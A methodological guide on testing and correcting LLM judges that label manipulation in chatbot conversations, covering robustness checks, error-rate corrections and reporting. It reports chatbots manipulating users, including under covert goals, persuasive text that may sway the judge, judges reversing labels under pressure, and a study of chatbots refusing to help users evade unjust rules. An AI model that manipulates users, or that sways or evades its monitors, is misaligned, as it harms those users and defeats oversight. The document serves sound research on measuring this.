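- **Paraphrase.** The wording changes but the meaning does not.
- **Length.** One version is longer and another shorter, with the same facts.
- **Repeat.** The judge labels identical copies.
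- **Graded scale.** A model writes new responses for each score on the scale. A second model checks the score, and the tool tries again if it is wrong.
- **Agent transcripts.** One model plans a series of edits to a long transcript and another carries them out, to introduce a violation or remove one.

A person can then accept, change or reject each generated item.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four benchmarks. They used sixteen original items from AgentHarm and ten from each of the others. FORTRESS covers national security and public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks carried out by AI agents. PERSUADE consists of school essays that the judge marks from 1 to 6. GPT-4o mini wrote the variations and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.5 replacing Sonnet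 on AgentHarm.

The table gives the share of labels that matched the target, averaged over the four judges.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout (range over three edits) | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% | 35% to 53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter version | 73% | Not reported | 48% |
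| Label flip | 50% | 63% | Not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout harm the judges' performance more than changes of meaning do, but the table gives only limited support for this. The scores measure whether the judge matched the target label, not whether its label changed, so a judge that was wrong about the original item can fail the layout test even if the new layout had no effect on it. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the target for only 38% of identical copies, and they did better than that on two of the three layout edits. On HarmBench, the layout scores were 6 to 18 points below the score for identical copies, which is better evidence of an effect. On FORTRESS, the judges did worst on label flips and paraphrases.

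The label-flip scores of 50% and 63% are more worrying, because random guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no label. The judges may have missed real violations, or the rewritten responses may not have been clear violations. The reviewers accepted all the variations on these three benchmarks without changes, but this check was weaker than Chen and colleagues', because reviewers who can see the intended label may be inclined to accept it.

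The samples are also too small to rank the judges. If a judge matches 7 targets out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on FORTRESS and HarmBench at a fraction of the others' cost. That is a good reason to include a cheap model in a comparison, but not enough evidence to choose this one.

On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 transcripts with an added violation, and the other three judges each caught 14. Gemini, however, wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 corrected transcripts. The reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts with added violations, but only 2 of the 16 corrected ones. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, which made the edits. A researcher who asks a model to add threats or guilt to a conversation may also get manipulation so mild that the label shouldn't change. Removing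 manipulation from real examples is probably easier to automate than adding it.

### Weaknesses behind a good overall score

Matched items can also show which errors a judge tends to miss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven judges choose the better of two answers and scored each judge separately on eight conditions. Four concern the error in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or a missing qualification. Three concern the style, length and order of the answers. The last tests whether the judge's explanation supports its choice. On the style, length and order conditions, a judge scores only if it chooses correctly in both versions, so a judge that is consistently wrong scores zero.

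To measure all eight on the same material, the researchers had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a flawed one to each of 2,092 questions. They then made a polished version of each pair, and another in which the flawed answer was about twice as long. These are scores for four of the judges on the 245 hardest items:

| Judge | Invented fact | Missing qualification | Longer wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
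| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 59% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 62% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 64% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy of the seven judges but was the second worst at catching missing qualifications. The researchers chose these items because at least one judge got them wrong, which lowers the scores and may exaggerate the differences. On the full set, most judges scored over 90% on most conditions. Sonnet also led overall (76%) on a separate set of 139 items that the researchers chose without using the judges' errors, but it caught only 37% of the missing qualifications there. Llama, which was fifth overall, caught 57%. That set has only 30 items with a missing qualification, so the gap is uncertain.

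In these results, judges compared two answers rather than labeling single conversations, and the order of answers has no equivalent in a manipulation study. But the weakness with omissions matters, because a chatbot can steer a user by making only true statements and not mentioning a fee. If the codebook counts this as manipulation, the researcher should include pairs that differ only in whether the fee is disclosed. Judges ranked similarly across six benchmarks on how they handled the order of answers, but their rankings on detecting errors carried over only partly. A researcher therefore can't rely on another study's results for error detection and has to test the judge on conversations like the ones it will label.

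### Judges that rarely reject

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that model judges err mostly by accepting invalid feedback as valid. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

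Combining judges did not solve the problem. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no vote could have caught those. A simple majority vote rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges had rejected raised this to 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. At those error rates and a prevalence of 2%, though, about seven of every eight flags would be false.

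The models are from 2025 or earlier and the task was checking code feedback, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current judge misses manipulation. Judges may also err in the other direction on other tasks. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models as annotators of tweets and found that their errors were not all in the same direction. One model, Zephyr, called 73% of offensive tweets harmless but wrongly flagged only 3% of inoffensive ones.

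Matched pairs measure both tendencies directly. The judge in the guilt-appeal example tends to miss manipulation, and a researcher who tested it only on harmless conversations would not discover this.

### When the judged text is itself persuasive

Labeling manipulation carries a risthat most labeling tasks don't, because manipulative text is written to influence whoever reads it, including the judge. A reply that convinces a user that an offer is honest might also convince the judge. The judge would then miss the most effective manipulation while still flagging clumsy attempts.

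Evidence that judges change their labels under pressure comes mainly from a different setting. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models on 14 labelling tasks, including safety, toxicity and recognising AI-written text. Each model labelled an item, and the researchers then objected to the label, either with a scripted challenge or through another model that adapted its arguments over ten turns. They also measured how often labels changed without an objection, by repeating the question, adding a meaningless string to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments.

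| Condition | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|
| No new information | 2% to 9%, depending on the judge |
| One scripted challenge, in two of the judges | 32% for GPT-5, 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Ten turns with an adaptive opponent | 62% to 91%, depending on the task |

A judge's consistency on repeat runs did not predict how well it resisted pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest labels when nothing meaningful changed (2%), but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found the same contrast. It also found that a judge's stated confidence did not identify which labels were easy to reverse.

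When judges in the Meta study changed a label, they moved away from the correct one in 56% to 63% of cases under scripted challenges and 70% with the adaptive opponent. A judge that starts out mostly right has more correct labels to lose, so most of its changes would be for the worse even if pressure affected correct and incorrect labels equally. If 65% of its yes-or-no labels were correct and it changed some at random, about 65% of the changes would be for the worse. The changes still lower accuracy. If 40 labels in 100 change and 60% of the changes are for the worse, the judge ends up with 8 fewer correct labels.

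The researchers chose borderline items, which inflates some of the rates at which labels changed. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of labels changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the share changed by the adaptive opponent was about the same. The researchers did not challenge human annotators in the same way, so it is unknown whether people would change their labels less often.

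Labelling a finished transcript is much less demanding, because nobody argues with the judge after it has decided. The researchers say the 2% to 9% range is the most relevant for this one-off labelling. But that range comes from meaningless strings, which contain no argument, so it doesn't measure the risk from persuasive text either. The challenges in the experiment addressed the judge and attacked its label, whereas the text in a transcript tries to sell the user a product or an opinion. The high rates therefore apply to a manipulation study only if it includes a conversation with the judge, for example if the researcher asks it to reconsider or has two judges debate.

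A more direct test needs conversations from an experiment that recorded how far each participant changed their mind, as Akbulut and colleagues' did. The researcher can compare the judge's recall on the manipulative conversations that changed people's minds most with its recall on those that changed them least. Lower recall on the first group could mean that the text influenced the judge, or that subtle manipulation is both more effective and harder to detect. Comparing individual annotators with the reference label on the same two groups helps to distinguish these explanations. If annotators do about equally well on both groups and the judge doesn't, the gap probably comes from a weakness in the judge rather than from harder conversations.

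One remedy is to warn the judge that the text may be misleading, but this can make it flag more text whether or not the text is manipulative. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were up to date, using a record that was sometimes incomplete. When the researchers warned them about the gaps or gave the record less authority, three of the four judges caught most of the faults they had been missing, but they also went back to raising false alarms on decoy documents. A judge given such a warning should therefore be rerun on the matched pairs to check how often it flags the clean versions.

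Disagreement between judges is also an easy way to find fragile labels. In the Meta study, the items on which the nine judges split before any pressure were the most likely to change later, with an average correlation of 0.59 in absolute value. This is another reason to have annotators read the conversations on which judges disagree.

### The whole battery

The following table combines the checks that vary the judge with those that vary the conversation.

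| Check | Statistic | What to do on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Kappa between runs; share of flags that recur | Lower the temperature, or take a majority vote over several runs |
| Reworded instructions | Agreement across wordings, beside agreement across identical runs | Clarify the rule, or combine labels from several wordings |
| Reordered or reformatted instructions | Share of labels that change; flags for each tactic | Ask about each tactic separately |
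| Second judge | Kappa between judges; number of flags and unusable labels from each | Have annotators label the disagreements, and report prevalence for each judge |
| Reworded conversation | Flip rate, beside that of identical reruns; share of pairs with both labels right | Read the conversations that flipped, and add examples in varied wording |
| Changed layout | The same | Remove formatting before the judge sees the text |
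| Changed length | The same, for longer and shorter versions separately | Add examples of long harmless replies and short manipulative ones |
| Swapped topic or political side | Pairs flagged on one side only, counted for each side | Don't compare rates between topics or sides until annotators have labelled a sample of each |
| Swapped model name | The same, for each name | Remove the names, unless the label depends on them |
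| Manipulation removed | Share of pairs with both labels right; pairs in which the judge flags both versions | Add counter-examples to the instructions |
| Manipulation added | Share of pairs with both labels right; pairs in which the judge flags neither version | Add examples of the tactic, or have people label it |
| More persuasive text | Recall on conversations that moved users most and least, for judge and annotators | Have people read more unflagged conversations of the persuasive kind |

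This battery of tests is a proposal. The studies of judges cite no standard from any official body, and each team has drawn up its own list of tests. Dev and colleagues write that researchers rarely measure judges' reliability systematically or report it beside their results. Manipulation studies mostly report how well the judge agrees with people. Some also compare judges, as Kran and colleagues did with three models and Sharma and colleagues with two. Published results from testing manipulation judges on edited conversations are hard to find.

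These checks have no agreed pass mark either, so researchers have to set their own before they see the results. For the neutral edits, the natural baseline is the flip rate on identical reruns. For the matched pairs, the pass mark should depend on the recall and specificity needed to support the study's claims.

Most of the effort goes into having people check the edits. With 100 matched pairs for each of eight tactics and three annotators per version, the check takes 4,800 labels. With 30 pairs per tactic, it takes 1,440, and the margin of error on each tactic is up to 18 percentage points. The smaller sample is still enough to reveal a tactic that the judge misses nearly every time.

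## Using the labels after the judge is accepted

A judge that passes its tests still mislabels some conversations. These mistakes shift any rate calculated from the labels, sometimes by more than the effect under study. Researchers can correct the rate with human labels, and the methods for doing so differ mainly in what they assume about the judge's mistakes.

### Correcting an observed rate

Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 90% of manipulative replies and 5% of harmless ones, so the rate it reports is a mixture:

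$$\text{observed rate} = \text{recall} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Solving this for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

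The correction matters most when the rate is low. Akbulut and colleagues observed at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. They did not report the judge's recall or specificity for "at least one cue", so the values of both in this table are assumptions, with recall set to 0.90 in every corrected row.

| Assumed specificity | Told to use the cues | Covert goal only | Ratio | Gap |
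|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.3% | 8.8% | 3.4 | 21.5 points |
| 0.98 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 4.2 | 24.4 points |
| 0.95 | 29.8% | 4.5% | 6.7 | 25.3 points |
| 0.92 | 27.2% | 1.0% | 28 | 26.2 points |
| 0.90 | 25.4% | −1.5% | None | 26.9 points |

With a specificity of 0.95, correcting for the judge's errors raises the ratio between the conditions from 3.4 to 6.7, because it halves the lower rate and barely changes the higher one. This judge's misses and false alarms cancel out when a third of replies are manipulative, which is close to the rate in the first condition. In the covert-goal condition, nearly all replies are harmless, so more than half of the judge's flags are false alarms. The correction fixes the rate but not the individual labels, so a researcher who wants to publish examples from that condition still has to read them.

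Lowering the specificity by 3 points, to 0.92, cuts the lower rate to 1.0% and raises the ratio to 28. At 0.90 the lower rate is negative, so the assumed specificity must be wrong. A judge that flagged 10% of harmless replies would have flagged more than 8.8% of replies overall.

The gap between the conditions is much more stable, because the correction only divides the observed gap by recall + specificity − 1, so "the instruction raised the rate by about 25 points" is a safer finding than "the instruction made cues 6.7 times as common".

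The observed rates also limit how low the judge's specificity can be. The judge flagged 1.9% of replies in synthetic conversations where the chatbot simply helped the user decide, so its specificity there was at least 98%. It probably raises more false alarms on replies that argue for one side, so the true covert-goal rate could plausibly be between the values in the 0.95 and 0.98 rows, or somewhat outside that range.

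### The margin of error after correction

Researchers have to estimate recall and specificity from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate among the $n$ replies that the judge labelled, $\theta$ is the corrected rate, $q_1$ is recall, and $q_0$ is specificity. The human annotators labelled $m_1$ replies as manipulative and $m_0$ as harmless.

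If the 0.90 comes from 200 manipulative replies and the 0.95 from 200 harmless ones, the corrected 4.5% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, however many replies the judge labels. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take more than 2,000 harmless replies labelled by humans. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels suggests about seven harmless replies for every manipulative one at an observed rate of 8.8%. Estimating recall requires many manipulative replies instead, so a study that reports both figures needs enough human labels of each kind.

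The extra uncertainty is worth reporting because an interval around the uncorrected rate can miss the true rate. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, that interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

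### Error rates that differ between conditions

The table above assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, which is doubtful because a model that manipulates without instructions may do so more subtly. If recall is 0.90 in the first condition but only 0.60 in the covert-goal condition, the covert-goal rate becomes 6.9% instead of 4.5%, and the ratio between the two rates is 4.3 instead of 6.7.

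Unequal error rates can also make two chatbots appear to differ when they don't. Suppose both manipulate in 4.5% of replies, but one writes more emotionally, so the judge's specificity is 0.92 on its replies and 0.95 on the other's. The judge will label 11.7% of the first chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the second's as manipulative. Correcting both rates with a specificity of 0.95 gives 7.9% and 4.5%, which widens the false gap.

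*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data. Mistral Large judged the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

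Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. A judge this poor should fail the tests in earlier sections, so a manipulation study should rarely face anything as bad.

Fiedler's results on maths questions are a more relevant warning. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The lack of a significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them when the true gap between conditions may be small. It is safer to have annotators label a random sample from each condition, although this doubles the labelling in a two-condition study.

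### Combining human labels with judge labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's rate without estimating recall or specificity. The judge labels every reply, annotators label a random sample of them, and the researcher uses the sample to measure how far off the judge's rate is. Suppose the judge flags 8.8% of all replies. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 95 and the annotators flag 48. The judge's rate is 4.7 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all replies is 8.8 − 4.7 = 4.1%.

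A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar{Y}$ is the annotators' rate in the sample, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the judge's rates among all replies and in the sample. The researcher chooses the weight $\lambda$ that gives the smallest error. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 gives the annotators' rate alone. In this example, the best weight is about 0.45, so the estimate is 4.8 + 0.45 × (8.8 − 9.5) = 4.5%.

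The next table compares the methods when annotators label a random sample of 1,000 replies per condition. It assumes a recall of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95, correct human labels, and enough judge labels that their sampling error is negligible.

| Method | Margin when the true rate is 29.8% | Margin when the true rate is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
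| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |

For the rare label, the Rogan-Gladen correction and the original prediction-powered method are both less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is the most precise in both columns. Matching its precision with human labels alone would take about 3,500 labels at the higher rate and 1,600 at the lower one.

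Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone.

PPI++ still needs a reasonable judge. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

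Prediction-powered methods also need a random sample from the population, but most validation sets contain extra manipulative items. If half of the labelled replies were manipulative, the same judge would flag only 47.5% of the labelled set. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the observed 8.8% would give 11.3%, which is further from the true 4.5% than the uncorrected figure. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of manipulative items differs between the validation set and the population, provided that the judge's recall and specificity are the same in both. They aren't the same if the researcher chose the labelled items for being hard. The simplest solution is to record each item's chance of selection and weight the labels accordingly.

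Design-based supervised learning, developed by Egami and colleagues, applies a similar idea to regressions, such as a test of whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users more often than others. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In its simplest form, a reply that no annotator has read keeps the judge's label. For a reply that annotators have read, the method takes the annotators' label minus the judge's, divides this difference by the reply's chance of being selected for annotation, and adds the result to the judge's label.

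If annotators read one reply in ten and reject one of the judge's flags, that reply's value becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9, which cancels out the nine similar false flags that, on average, nobody checked. The researcher then runs the regression on these adjusted values. The method allows for any pattern of mistakes by the judge, as long as the researcher knows every reply's chance of selection and none is zero. The result is noisier, though, because a few values such as −9 can have a large influence on it.

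### How the choice of judge can change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often a study would reach the wrong conclusion if it used a judge's labels without correction. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, relabelled the texts with 18 models, and tested 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

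Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models for about 50%. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a significant effect 94% of the time, or 70% with only the seven best models. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction 68% of the time. A researcher who tried several judges and reported the most interesting result could therefore often report an effect that is absent or reversed in the human labels.

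All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones should make fewer mistakes. Wrong conclusions were most common near the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), where changing a few labels can change the result, so some of them would probably also have appeared with a second group of annotators. High accuracy didn't reliably prevent them. On one task, some labels scored 0.93 on weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

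Two related correction methods, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Confidence-driven inference sends annotators more of the items that the judge is likely to get wrong. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and judge labels without correction.

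In a study of manipulation, it is sensible to choose the judge, its instructions and the correction method before testing any hypothesis, and to report the result for every judge tried. If a finding holds with only one judge, the researcher should collect more human labels before publishing it.

### Sending some conversations to people

A researcher can have people label the conversations that the judge is likely to get wrong, instead of correcting for its mistakes afterwards. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a version of this in which a cheap judge labels an item only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a stronger model. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the item stays unlabelled. The researchers used 500 human labels to set the thresholds so that the judges' answers would match the human majority at a chosen rate.

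In a test on pairs of summaries, the target was 90% agreement. GPT-4 never reached the target when it had to judge every pair. The cascade reached it in 91% of 1,000 runs but judged only 56% of the pairs. Annotators could label the other 44%.

Judges' stated confidence was too high to be a good guide to which items to pass on. Jung and colleagues instead ran each judge five times, each time with example labels from a different annotator, and measured confidence by how much the runs agreed. With GPT-4 as the judge, this roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. The models are long out of date, but a researcher could use the same approach with current ones.

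An overall agreement target doesn't work for a rare label, since a judge that never flags anything would meet it. The researcher should set separate thresholds for flagged and unflagged conversations. Annotators should also review a random sample of the conversations the judge labeled confidently, because otherwise they would never see its confident mistakes.

Some judges make mistakes mostly in one direction, which makes them useful for screening. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied whether chatbots refuse to help users evade unjust rules. Its judge, GPT-5.4, also marked whether a refusal cited some independent harm, such as physical danger. Two reviewers checked 200 of the judge's evaluations. The judge reported harm too often, and its kappas with the reviewers were only 0.557 and 0.495. But whenever it reported no harm, the reviewers' consensus agreed. When it reported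 that the chatbot had not considered the reasons against the rule, the consensus agreed 96% of the time.

A judge for harm that fails a kappa threshold of 0.6 could still save annotators a lot of work if they checked only its "yes" labels. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80 on 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are manipulative. It flags 196 of those and 1,960 that are not manipulative. Annotators then read 2,156 conversations instead of 10,000 and can find nearly all the manipulation.

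When the label is rare, however, the reliability of a judge's "no" is weaker evidence of the judge's quality, because nearly every "no" is correct even if the judge is poor. A researcher who wants to screen for manipulation with a judge should therefore measure its recall. The number of checks also matters. If 60 of the 200 evaluations in Pattison and colleagues' study were "no", a perfect score on those 60 would still be compatible with an error rate of about 5%.

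### When to validate again

A validation applies to one judge, with one set of instructions, on one kind of conversation. When any of these changes, the researcher needs to check whether the error rates still hold.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge model, version or instructions | Run the new judge on the saved human-labelled items, repeat the robustness battery, and relabel the whole dataset so that it doesn't mix two judges |
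| New subject area | Have annotators label a random sample from it |
| New language | Do the same with fluent annotators, and check their agreement with one another first |
| New chatbot | Have annotators label a random sample of its replies |
| New definition in the codebook | Have annotators relabel the test items, then run the judge with the new definition |

Fiedler notes that researchers can run a new judge on the existing labelled items, so a new judge is the easiest change to check. They should save the exact text of those items as well as the labels. If they have already used the items to adjust the judge's instructions, they need new items.

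A judge's accuracy can change when it labels a new chatbot, which is easy to overlook because the judge and the codebook stay the same. In Fiedler's study, the same judge was far worse at assessing one model's biology answers than another's.

A small check of the judge's error rates can reliably detect only large changes. With 100 harmless items from each of two subjects, a researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 95% to 83%. Detecting a drop from 95% to 92%, which was enough to cut the covert-goal rate from 4.5% to 1.0%, would take about 1,050 harmless items from each. If the study reports a low rate, estimating it directly from a fresh random sample is better than relying on a small check of the old error rates.

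### What to report

Fiedler and Baumann and colleagues both publish recommendations for reporting. For labels of manipulation, the most useful items are:

- The judge's exact version, settings and full instructions, and every other judge and wording that the researcher tried.
- The codebook, the number of annotators, and their agreement with one another on each label.
- How the researcher chose the human-labelled items, including each item's chance of selection.
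- The judge's recall and specificity for each label and condition, with intervals and the number of human labels behind them.
- The uncorrected rate, the corrected rate and the correction method, including whether the conditions share one set of error rates.
- What the intervals cover, such as sampling error in the judge's labels, in the human labels or in both.
- The number of items for which the judge returned no usable label.
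- The results of the robustness battery, including any checks that the judge failed.
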